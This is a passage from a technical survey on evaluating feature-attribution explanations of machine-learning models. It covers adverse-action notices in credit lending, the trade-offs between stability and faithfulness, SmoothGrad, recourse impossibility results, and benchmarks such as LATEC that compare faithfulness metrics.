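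According to Shanklin and colleagues, recent changes in federal policy have left this duty in place. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau clarified that lenders must give applicants accurate reasons for a decision even when a complex algorithm makes it. In 2025, it withdrew that guidance and a related 2023 circular as part of a broader withdrawal. A final rule in 2026 then removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. The guidance specific to algorithms is gone, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply.

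The notices have two purposes: to discourage lenders from discriminating by making them state their grounds, and to let applicants use those grounds to correct errors or improve their next application.

Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

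1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name. Several measures of credit history might become one factor, for example.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The variant replaces groups of factors with their reference values and correlates the fall in the score with the proportion of the notice's factors in each group. This shows what the bank's procedure treats as a good notice. But they derived the test from the procedure, so the notice that the procedure selects always comes first, and coming first is no evidence that the notice gives the right reasons.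 The bank still needs a reason to think this test suits a refusal notice.

They find good reasons to use someone who only just qualified as the reference profile. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and a comparison with a borderline case shows where they fell short. One example method in the official interpretation uses the average for people at or slightly above the passing score. Another uses the average for all applicants, so the interpretation also permits a looser comparison. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a borderline reference, but its inventors illustrate it with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

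A lender that follows this advice must still choose a reference applicant, and that choice can change the reason it gives. Suppose that the hypothetical lender, whose risk score is the loan size in tens of thousands of dollars times the number of missed payments, approves scores of 2 or less. The applicant who wants $30,000 and has missed one payment scores 3. Two possible references would pass and differ from the applicant in only one respect. The first wants $20,000 and has missed one payment, which is just enough to pass, so the loan size accounts for the whole difference in scores. The second wants $30,000 and has missed no payments, so the missed payment accounts for all of it.

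The setting gives less guidance on interactions. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the score is the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability that rises with the risk. Delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. Shapley values assign 2 points to each of these two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries would. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

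One alternative is to rank each factor by the effect of correcting it alone. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this fails when two factors are both bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to have any effect. Working out the effects of three possible notices shows that the method also does badly in their first example.

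| Reasons named | Fall in score if the applicant corrects both | Points added if only these two are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries (largest Shapley values) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history and high credit use (largest single effects) | 4 | 4 |
| Delinquency and high credit use | 7 | 3 |

The middle column shows what comprehensiveness measures, and the right-hand column shows what sufficiency measures. An applicant who can correct everything on the list gains most from the last notice. The notice based on Shapley values best identifies problems that would raise the risk on their own. The two possible meanings of a refusal notice therefore lead to different reasons, and the passages that Shanklin and colleagues quote do not settle which meaning is correct in law.

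They leave open how to treat interactions and postpone the other two choices, the favourable response and the method of combination, to later work. Their analysis gives a lender a reason to change its reference profile and a clearer list of what it still has to decide, but it does not yet give the lender a test.

### Matching properties to tasks

The purpose can also determine how much robustness matters. Subhash and colleagues propose identifying which properties a task needs, so that developers can screen explainers by computer before paying for a user study. They generally recommend making explanations as robust as possible while maintaining a minimum level of faithfulness.

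An auditor checking a model for discrimination might change only the gender recorded in a file. If this small change to the input changes the model's output, the explanation should change by about as much as the output, according to one fairness measure that Subhash and colleagues describe. That change in the explanation would count against the explainer in a robustness score, even though the auditor needs to see it.

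In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested whether different tasks need explanations with different properties. They constructed attributions that were robust, sparse (with few non-zero numbers), both or neither, and made each kind as faithful as its constraints allowed. They tried these first on simulated users (small decision trees) and then on people recruited online, who used the attributions to answer questions about the health of fictional aliens. Of the 287 people, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left a median of only 10 for each combination of task and explanation.

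Some participants had to say whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. The score's formula followed a general trend with small wiggles around it. The most faithful attributions described the wiggle at each input, while the robust ones described the trend, which better predicted the effect of a change. A refused applicant deciding whether to ask for a smaller loan faces the same kind of question, so robustness seems to deserve priority there.

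Other participants had to decide whether a doctor had relied on a forbidden trait, much as a compliance officer checks whether a credit model used gender. Faithfulness mattered most for this task because the doctor often relied on the trait only slightly, and the attributions built purely for faithfulness could show this.

The evidence is stronger for the second task, where the most faithful attributions beat all three alternatives. On the what-if questions, the robust attributions beat only the sparse ones across all participants. The other expected differences appeared only among the better-performing half of each group. Nofshin and colleagues also chose formulas that put the properties in conflict, and favoured questions on which simulated users did best with the attributions they expected to win. The experiment is therefore evidence that the best property can depend on the task, but not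 of how often this happens with real models.

The what-if result may also have less to do with robustness than it seems. The most faithful attributions described the model's behaviour very close to the input, but participants had to judge the effect of a larger change. The trend might also have scored better on a faithfulness test that used changes of that size. If so, the original test had what Shanklin and colleagues would call the wrong comparison inputs for the task.

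Some researchers think useful work can begin before the purpose is clear. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that robust explanations can help evaluators with a poorly defined objective, because findings that recur across explanations can help them refine it. Moshkovitz and colleagues also accept that research can start from a property or an application instead of a definition. This is reasonable for a developer exploring a model. A lender's position is different because an applicant will act on the reasons in its notice, whether or not the lender has worked out what they mean.

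### Who chooses the test

If the right test depends on the context, a company that sells or uses an explainer can choose a test that favors it. In the example with four features, each of the three attributions ranks first on one test, so three vendors could each claim to offer the most faithful explanation. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work on a related danger, that ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are hard to contest. A lender could try one defensible reference profile after another until an awkward reason no longer appeared in its notices.

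A single compulsory test would prevent this, but whoever wrote it would still have to make the three choices, and the same choices would then apply to refusal notices, medical diagnoses and debugging.

Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the choices behind a test and the reasons for them. Outsiders can then challenge a poor justification. But a company can write a persuasive justification after it has seen the results. Declaring the test in advance would be a stronger safeguard, much as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before the trial begins. A lender would record the reference profile, the grouping of features, the number of reasons and the treatment of interactions before computing any scores.

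Such a declaration would be useful even when nobody intends to mislead. In the second fraud experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues settled the weights in their measure of lost revenue after the analysts had finished. Nothing suggests they did so to get a particular result, but readers have to take that on trust.

Declaring a test in advance has limits. A lender could try several tests in private and then declare the one it liked, so an outside auditor would need to repeat the declared test on new applications. If the test turned out to be faulty, for example because the model behaves erratically when features are missing, the lender would need a way to replace it and explain why. For choices that the setting leaves open, such as the two reference profiles above, the lender could declare both and report how often the main reason for refusal differs between them.

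## Whether a stable explanation can be wrong

A model with two features is enough to test whether stability and faithfulness go together. The model outputs the larger of the two features, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), and the baseline is zero for both. The four explanation methods are the gradient, occlusion, SHAP and a constant explainer, which ignores the model and assigns 0.5 to each feature for every input.

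Stability can be measured by dividing the distance between two explanations by the distance between their inputs. The inputs (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) are 0.014 apart and have the same output. Only the larger feature affects the output, so the gradient is (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second. These gradients are 1.41 apart, which gives a ratio of 100. SHAP goes from (0.26, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.26) and occlusion from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01), so both have a ratio of 1. The constant explainer has a ratio of 0.

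Faithfulness can be tested on the input (0.9, 0.1), whose output is 0.9. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.8, removing x₂ changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 0.9. SHAP's attributions of 0.85 and 0.05 predict drops of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.9, so its infidelity, the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, is 0.0017. The last column of the table shows results for the same test with smaller changes, lowering one feature at a time by 0.1. SHAP and occlusion attributions describe the removal of a whole feature, so this column uses each attribution divided by its feature's value.

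| Explainer | Ratio for the close pair | Infidelity, removals | Infidelity, changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100 | 0.0033 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| SHAP | 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.095 | 0.0025 |

The most stable explainer is the least faithful in both columns. The gradient is by far the least stable, yet it predicts the smaller changes exactly and ties with occlusion on removals. Which explainer is most faithful depends on the perturbation, as it did with the lender's formula.

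Explainers that developers actually use can also be partly insensitive to the model, though less so than a constant explainer. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of an image network and compared each explainer's heat maps before and after. The rank correlation between the two sets of maps was 0.57 for the gradient and 0.62 for SmoothGrad when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but only 0.17 and 0.10 when they kept the signs. Some resemblance is legitimate, because the network's other layers kept what they had learned. Even so, a SmoothGrad map without signs can look much the same whether the last layer is trained or random.

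### Stability and faithfulness on real models

Khan and colleagues compare SHAP and LIME on both astuteness and PGI, the change in a model's output when a tester perturbs the top-ranked features. The table below gives the area under the astuteness curve and the PGI for each method. Higher is better for both measures.

| Model and data | Astuteness, SHAP | Astuteness, LIME | PGI, SHAP | PGI, LIME |
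|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, simulated data | 0.198 | 0.379 | 0.320 | 0.250 |
| Neural network, home-equity loans | 0.130 | 0.506 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Neural network, criminal defendants | 0.276 | 0.515 | 0.274 | 0.232 |
| Neural network, incomes | 0.085 | 0.206 | 0.530 | 0.670 |
| Logistic regression, simulated data | 0.209 | 0.029 | 0.171 | 0.154 |
| Logistic regression, home-equity loans | 0.177 | 0.045 | 0.121 | 0.156 |
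| Logistic regression, criminal defendants | 0.160 | 0.352 | 0.128 | 0.108 |
| Logistic regression, incomes | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.391 | 0.420 |

In Khan and colleagues' figures, the more astute explainer is also the more faithful one, as measured by PGI, in two of eight cases. It has the lower PGI in five, and the explainers tie in one. Khan and colleagues do not report this count.

The count is too small to show that astute explainers are less faithful. If the two scores were unrelated, a split at least this uneven across seven cases would occur by chance 45 per cent of the time. Astuteness also depends on the size of the attributions, while PGI depends only on their order. But the figures don't support using astuteness in place of a faithfulness test.

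Yeh and colleagues provide a second comparison, using 50 images from each collection. Sensitivity here is the largest change in the explanation under a small change to the image, so lower values are better in every column. "Square" is the explanation that minimises infidelity when a tester removes square patches.

| Explanation | Digits, sensitivity | Digits, infidelity | Photographs, sensitivity | Photographs, infidelity |
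|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 2.38 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 0.29 | 1.88 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Square | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Square has the lowest infidelity by construction, since the test also removes square patches. Its sensitivity is more informative, because Square was the most stable explanation in the table on digits but the least stable on photographs. A practitioner who chose by stability would therefore have picked the most faithful explanation for digits and rejected it first for photographs. Some of its instability may be sampling noise, because Yeh and colleagues estimated the explanation from random patches.

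### Instability from the model and from the explainer

Instability can still be a useful warning sign. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation changes much more than the model does between neighbouring inputs, its infidelity must be high for at least one of those inputs.

The close pair from the first example shows why. Lower x₁ by 0.5 in both inputs. At (0.51, 0.50), the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 0.5, and at (0.50, 0.51) it predicts no change. The output actually falls by 0.01 in the first case and stays the same in the second. The two predictions are 0.5 apart but the true answers are only 0.01 apart, so the errors must add up to at least 0.49, however they divide between the two inputs. In general,

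worst infidelity nearby ≥ ( (A − B − B′) / 2 )²

where A is the most that the predicted effects change between the input and a neighbour, on average over the perturbations. B is the most that the model's output changes between them, and B′ is the same quantity after the perturbation. The bound applies when A is larger than B and B′ together.

For a constant explainer, A is zero and the bound is uninformative, so a practitioner can use excess instability to reject an explanation but cannot use stability to accept one.

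The bound also depends on the size of the perturbation. If the tester lowers x₁ by 0.001 instead of 0.5, the gradient correctly predicts a fall of 0.001 at the first input and none at the second. The explanation is unstable because the model stops responding to x₁ between the two inputs, and an explainer that removed this instability would misstate the effect of a small change.

Other instability comes from the explainer. Khan and colleagues point out that LIME can optionally sort each feature's values into bins for tabular data. If a bin ends at $30,000, applicants who ask for $29,999 and $30,001 can receive completely different explanations, even from a model that treats them alike. Binning can also remove instability that an explanation would otherwise inherit from the model, because two applicants in the same bins for every feature receive identical explanations if LIME draws enough samples,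 even if the model treats them differently. Subhash and colleagues make the more general point that an explanation's robustness partly reflects how sharply the model curves, but some explainers change faster than the model does.

When two inputs get different attributions, a practitioner can check whether the difference comes from the explainer or the model by making the same alteration to both inputs and running the model. If the outputs change in the same way, the explainer added the difference. If they change differently, the explanations should differ too.

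A developer can fix instability that the explainer adds by changing the explainer or its settings, but instability inherited from the model calls for a different model. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, which agrees with Khan and colleagues' theorems on smooth models. The "free" case in the title is a robust model.

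A smoother model can also make explanations more faithful, because a gradient describes a straight line perfectly and a gentle curve fairly well. Yeh and colleagues prove that limiting a model's curvature limits both the sensitivity and the infidelity of its gradient. They also compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to resist images altered to fool it. SHAP's sensitivity was 0.35 on the ordinary network and 0.23 on the resistant one, and its infidelity fell from 1.20 to 0.14. Part of the drop in infidelity may come from scale, since infidelity is measured in squared units of the output and a network trained this way may respond less to any change.

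Across models, stability and faithfulness can rise together because low curvature improves both. This does not help a practitioner choose among explainers for one fixed model, because the curvature is the same for every explainer.

### When smoothing improves both

With a fixed model, a developer can still smooth the explainer by averaging its attributions over neighbouring inputs, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. Yeh and colleagues argue that the right amount of smoothing improves stability and faithfulness together, and they prove a theorem for each. The first states that the smoothed explanation's sensitivity is at most the average sensitivity of the original explanations nearby. The second states that

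infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity nearby before smoothing.

C₁ compares how much the model's response to a perturbation varies among neighbours with how badly the neighbours' attributions predict the response at the input itself. It is small when the response varies little relative to that prediction error. C₂ is at most 1 and is small when the neighbours' errors have opposite signs and cancel in the average.

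The theorem guarantees an improvement only when the factor in front is below 1. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, C₂ has to be below 0.6. Yeh and colleagues state the result for any C₁ up to about 0.71, but the bound is meaningful only when C₁ is below 0.25, because the denominator is zero at that value and negative above it. The improvement is also relative to the average infidelity in the neighbourhood, which they say is usually very close to the infidelity at the input. The theorem therefore shows that smoothing does not necessarily reduce faithfulness, but a developer cannot assume that a given model meets the conditions.

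The effect is easy to calculate for the maximum of two features. The table shows SmoothGrad's results on the same tests as before, using noise of different standard deviations.

| Noise | Ratio for the close pair | Infidelity, removals | Infidelity, changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.0033 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.0033 | below 0.00001 |
| 0.35 | 1.6 | 0.0015 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.0037 | 0.0002 |
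| 1 | 0.56 | 0.026 | 0.0008 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.095 | 0.0025 |

A little noise removes most of the instability with almost no downside. Noise of 0.35 more than halves the infidelity for removals, which makes SmoothGrad slightly more faithful than SHAP. Removing x₁ takes the input past the point where x₂ becomes the larger feature. The plain gradient doesn't reflect that change, but SmoothGrad's average includes a few inputs beyond that point. More noise gives x₂ too much credit, and with unlimited noise SmoothGrad becomes the constant explainer. Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern on digits. As they widened the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity fell, while infidelity fell at first and then rose.

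The right amount of smoothing depends on the model. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two features, a and b, that stays within half a point of their average but climbs in steps, responding only to a on some steps and only to b on others. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient gives b no weight, yet raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Attributions of 0.5 for each feature predict that rise exactly. These constant attributions, which ranked last for the maximum, are the best simple summary of this function, and they are perfectly stable in both cases.

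In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, smoothing never made sensitivity or infidelity worse, but the gains were uneven. On digits, it cut the gradient's sensitivity in half and its infidelity by a fifth. On photographs, infidelity fell by 0.01 or did not change.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether people learned more from the smoothed maps. Each image had a photograph of a bird or frog in one half and a written caption in the other. One network had learned to use only the photograph and another only the caption, and 16 people tried to work out which half each network used. They were right 47 per cent of the time with the gradient and 50 per cent with its smoothed version, where guessing would give 50. Smoothing had lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people still couldn't tell from the maps what the network relied on. With an explanation that had zero infidelity, they were right 88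 per cent of the time. That explanation had an advantage, because it was built by removing the left or right half of the image, and people were asked which half mattered. Each percentage comes from only 32 answers.

### When smoothing costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian disagree that smoothing improves both faithfulness and robustness. They prove that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and argue that this trade-off exists for any model. They report supporting results for six explainers and four types of network. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, also treat faithfulness and robustness as competing goals.

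Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of faithfulness. One of the definitions that Tadesse and colleagues use is how closely an explanation matches the gradient. By that definition, the gradient is perfectly faithful, so smoothing can't improve it. An explanation can be both perfectly faithful and the same for every input only if the gradient never changes, which is true only of linear models. Tadesse and colleagues add that Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to matching the gradient in a common setting. Yeh and colleagues instead measure the effects of large changes, which the gradient can get wrong, so smoothing can help. The last two columns of the table above show both situations. Some smoothing helps for removals, but no amount helps for changes of 0.1.

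The trade-off is a concern when a reader wants to know what would happen if an applicant asked for $100 less, but a smoothed explanation may be more useful for knowing what would happen if the applicant halved the loan.

Smoothing can also fail to make explanations more stable. Tadesse and colleagues found that on a sum of cubes, more smoothing made SmoothGrad less faithful without changing its robustness. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise with standard deviation s gives 3x² + 3s². Every attribution goes up by the same amount, so the differences between explanations don't change. On exponential functions, they found that smoothing could make both robustness and faithfulness worse. The gradient of eˣ is eˣ, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 multiplies it by about 1.65, which increases the differences between explanations by the same factor.

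This doesn't contradict the first smoothing theorem, whose limit is the average sensitivity near the input. On an exponential curve, that average is higher than the sensitivity at the input itself. Tadesse and colleagues also gave all pairs of inputs equal weight, including distant ones, which is a harsher test than most robustness scores use. For cubes and exponentials, though, the algebra gives the same result for close pairs.

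Their own method requires the user to choose a weight for each property, then computes the attributions that best satisfy the weighted mixture. The user can see how much faithfulness they are giving up for stability, which they can't see from a smoothing setting.

SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the model. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) describes such methods as removing fine detail that the network relies on and explaining the surrogate that results. Little is lost if that detail is noise left over from training. But if a credit model has a sharp cut-off at $30,000, blurring hides it from the applicants just above the line, who could benefit most from knowing about it.

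*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) interprets the lost detail as error. Its method for stabilising attributions, MeTFA, slightly lowered some explainers' scores on standard faithfulness tests but raised their scores on versions that allow for noise. The paper suggests that the original explanations had fitted artefacts that disappear when the input changes slightly. This is plausible, but the noise-tolerant tests come from the same paper as the method, and such tests are likely to favour explanations designed to withstand noise. An artefact that changes the output is also part of the model's behaviour, and a lender would want to know about it.

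### Advice that has to jump

No explainer can always be both stable and useful for the common purpose of recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) show this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever a change within the person's reach would get a better decision, the attribution points in the direction of such a change. Their standard of robustness is lenient, requiring only that the attribution change continuously with the input, however steeply.

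Suppose a lender approves loans of up to $20,000, and also loans of $40,000 or more because those require collateral, but refuses everything in between. Applicants can change their request by up to $15,000. Someone who asks for $22,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so the attribution for loan size must be negative, while someone who asks for $38,000 can succeed only by asking for more, so the attribution must be positive. If the attribution changes without a jump, it must be zero somewhere between $25,000 and $35,000. An applicant at that point could succeed by asking for either less or more, yet the explanation gives loan size no weight.

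Fokkema and colleagues use the same argument with f(x) = x² to introduce their theorem. They prove that for almost any way of defining a better outcome, there is a continuous model for which no attribution can be both robust and recourse sensitive. SmoothGrad is always continuous, so it must fail to provide recourse for some models. On x², it returns zero at x = 0, although moving in either direction would raise the output.

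The theorem shows that such models exist, but many models are not among them. Fokkema and colleagues prove that both properties are achievable when the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside it. Every refused applicant then has a single nearest approved point, and similar applicants have similar nearest points. Linear models meet this condition. Fokkema and colleagues expect trouble with most models in practical use, including decision trees and neural networks, though they don't measure how often.

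The points where advice has to change abruptly may be rare, but everyone close to one has a near neighbour who receives very different advice. When the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, because the explanation is meant to help people change the decision. They also suggest listing all the directions that would work. The applicant who wants $30,000 would then learn about both options, and the list could change gradually even where a single recommendation cannot.

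The zero attribution on x² is faithful by one standard, because the slope at that point is zero. The theorem therefore shows a conflict between stability and usefulness for one task, and an explanation that isn't useful for that task can still describe the model correctly.

### Agreement between explainers

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, and that some findings should recur across methods. It cites earlier work in which robustness performed well as a criterion for faithfulness, but accepts that results may depend on how one measures faithfulness. The bound on excess instability supports part of this argument, because a robustness requirement excludes explanations that vary more than the model does. The requirement cannot exclude a stable explanation that is wrong, so the argument relies on agreement between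 methods to do that.

Agreement between explanation methods is stronger evidence that they are right when they make different mistakes. Suppose three methods each have a 70 per cent chance of identifying the most important of ten features, and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent and all three pick the same feature, it is the right one more than 99 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes because they share a flaw, the chance is still 70 per cent.

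Explainers share many flaws, such as missing features that already match the baseline. Fokkema and colleagues describe a website that rejects a profile photograph if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected photograph, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and a standard version of LIME all gave every pixel an attribution of zero, even though the user could have fixed the photograph by darkening the background. SHAP and another version of LIME gave different results, but these did not help the user either.

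Methods can also agree on a result that is true but misleading. For the input (0.51, 0.50), the gradient, occlusion and SHAP all rank x₁ first. A reader would probably conclude that the output depends mainly on x₁. But removing x₁ lowers the output by only 0.01, because x₂ then determines the output.

Agreement between methods is better evidence when they work in different ways, for example when one uses gradients and another removes features, and when the agreement persists after the baseline changes. A practitioner can also run the same methods on a copy of the model with random weights. If they agree about as closely on that copy, their agreement is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

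## Whether faithfulness tests agree with one another

A practitioner who runs several faithfulness tests hopes that the same explainer will score best on all of them. If a different explainer scores best on each test, the practitioner must then choose between the tests.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) studied whether faithfulness tests agree in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits. As with faithfulness, there is no known true value of intelligence to check a test against, so psychologists check whether the test gives consistent results.

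Tomsett and colleagues used one network, which classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection with 86 per cent accuracy. They compared four explanation methods: the size of the gradient, the gradient times the input, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers as relevance scores. As a control, they added an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a photograph without using the network.

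Each map was scored with three tests. The usual deletion test removes pixels from the highest attribution down. The second removes them from the lowest up, so the network's confidence should fall slowly if the map is faithful. The third changes one pixel at a time and correlates the changes in output with the attributions. Each test replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

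### Consistency between images and between tests

Inter-rater reliability treats each of the 10,000 test photographs as a judge that ranks the explainers, and asks whether the judges agree. Tomsett and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every photograph gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, for deleting the 100 pixels rated highest and replacing them with the average colour. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, and to 0.13 when random colours also replaced the average colour. The single-pixel test had an alpha of 0.04, or 0.09 without the edge detector. An average over thousands of photographs was therefore a poor guide to which explainer would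 score best on the next one.

A low alpha can reflect real differences between photographs rather than a faulty test. If the gradient were more faithful on frogs and SHAP on trucks, a perfect test would rank them differently from photograph to photograph. Nor does a high alpha show that a test measures faithfulness, since a test that always ranked the explainers alphabetically would score 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of these reliability checks, also warns that a reliable metric may not measure what it is meant to.

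Internal consistency reliability is the degree to which different tests measure the same thing. For each explainer, Tomsett and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between two tests' scores across the photographs. The first three rows of the table use the average colour.

| Tests compared | Gradient size | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
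| Single-pixel and highest-first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel and lowest-first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Highest-first, random and average colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Both deletion tests record how far the network's confidence falls. A large fall is good when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and bad when the lowest-ranked are. If the correlations use these raw scores, as the definitions suggest, SHAP's 0.77 in the third row means the tests disagree, with photographs that scored well on one tending to score badly on the other. This is probably because the network's confidence on some photographs falls easily whichever pixels are removed, so the scores depend partly on the photograph and not only on the explanation. In the highest-first test, different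 explainers' scores also rose and fell together from photograph to photograph, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67.

The two deletion tests also ranked the explainers in opposite orders. Gradient times input ranked first in the test that deleted the highest-scoring pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, but last in the test that deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best in the lowest-first test, so someone who used only that test might have chosen a method that ignores the network.

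Tomsett and colleagues traced this reversal to two causes. First, an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Second, gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative attributions, which the lowest-first test deletes first. Deleting them should raise the network's confidence, but on 59 per cent of the photographs confidence was already above 99 per cent, so it had little room to rise. On the 1,600 photographs where confidence was 80 per cent or less, both explainers beat random deletion.

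With only one network and one dataset, the experiment shows that faithfulness tests can conflict, not how often they do.

### Twenty metrics on images and 3D data

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, looked for conflicts on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 explainers and nine datasets of images, 3D scans and point clouds (objects described by points in space), with three types of model for each kind of data. Some explainers do not work on every model, which leaves 378 combinations of explainer, model and dataset. They scored each combination with 20 metrics, using 50 inputs for each of the 7,560 resulting pairings. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness, and three measure complexity, or how widely an explanation spreads its attributions.

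Klein and colleagues measured conflict among the eleven faithfulness metrics by testing whether an explainer's ranks varied significantly less across the metrics than random ranks would. On images, the ranks met this standard in 44 per cent of cases, averaged over the 14 explainers that work on every model. The figure was 100 per cent for Expected Gradients and zero for occlusion.

The remaining cases were not necessarily random, because eleven ranks are too few to detect moderate agreement reliably. Still, the agreement was weak. On ResNet-50, a common image network, an explainer's faithfulness ranks had an average standard deviation of 3.35 places, compared with about 4 for random ranks among 14 explainers.

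The table shows how six explainers ranked on images. Pixel flipping and region perturbation are deletion tests that remove pixels and square patches, respectively. ROAD also removes pixels, but fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels to keep the image realistic. LRP Attention combines relevance scores with a transformer's attention weights, so it was ranked only on transformers.

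| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | Insertion | ROAD | Infidelity | Mean of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Expected Gradients | 6 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 5.9 |
| LRP Attention | 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 17 | 3 | 7.6 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 16 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 9.3 |
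| LIME | 14 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 14.7 |

Guided backpropagation, which can produce convincing maps for an untrained network, ranks first on faithfulness correlation and last on ROAD. Occlusion ranks third when the test removes patches, as occlusion itself does, but sixteenth when the test removes pixels. Klein and colleagues conclude that much of the conflict arises because some metrics work in similar ways to some explainers.

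Metrics that work in similar ways also rank explanation methods similarly. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion form one such group, and faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate form another. ROAD was designed to correct a flaw in deletion tests, and it correlates negatively with them. The correlation alone doesn't establish whether the correction works, in which case the older tests have given high scores to the wrong explanation methods on these images, or whether it fails and ROAD's scores are the misleading ones.

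### How LATEC ranks explainers

Klein and colleagues do not average the raw scores, which have different units and sometimes extreme values. After rescaling the scores, they take four steps:

1. Take the median score over the 50 inputs for each explainer, model, dataset and metric.
2. Average these medians over all the models and datasets for one kind of data.
3. Rank the explainers on each metric separately.
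4. Report each explainer's mean and median rank, with the standard deviation across metrics as a warning of conflict.

They recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice. It averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, so the user does not have to pick one. It seldom does badly on images. It never ranks below eleventh on a faithfulness metric, and its mean rank for robustness, 4.2, is the best of the 17.

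Klein and colleagues say that Expected Gradients ranks consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness, but their table supports this only in part. On images, DeepLIFT SHAP has a better mean rank for faithfulness than Expected Gradients. On point clouds, seven of the 14 explainers beat it on faithfulness and seven on robustness. Expected Gradients also comes last on complexity for images.

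Its second place for faithfulness on images depends partly on counting similar metrics separately. If each of the two groups of similar metrics counts only once, its mean rank worsens from 5.9 to 6.9, and its lead over the third-place explainer shrinks from 1.2 places to 0.1.

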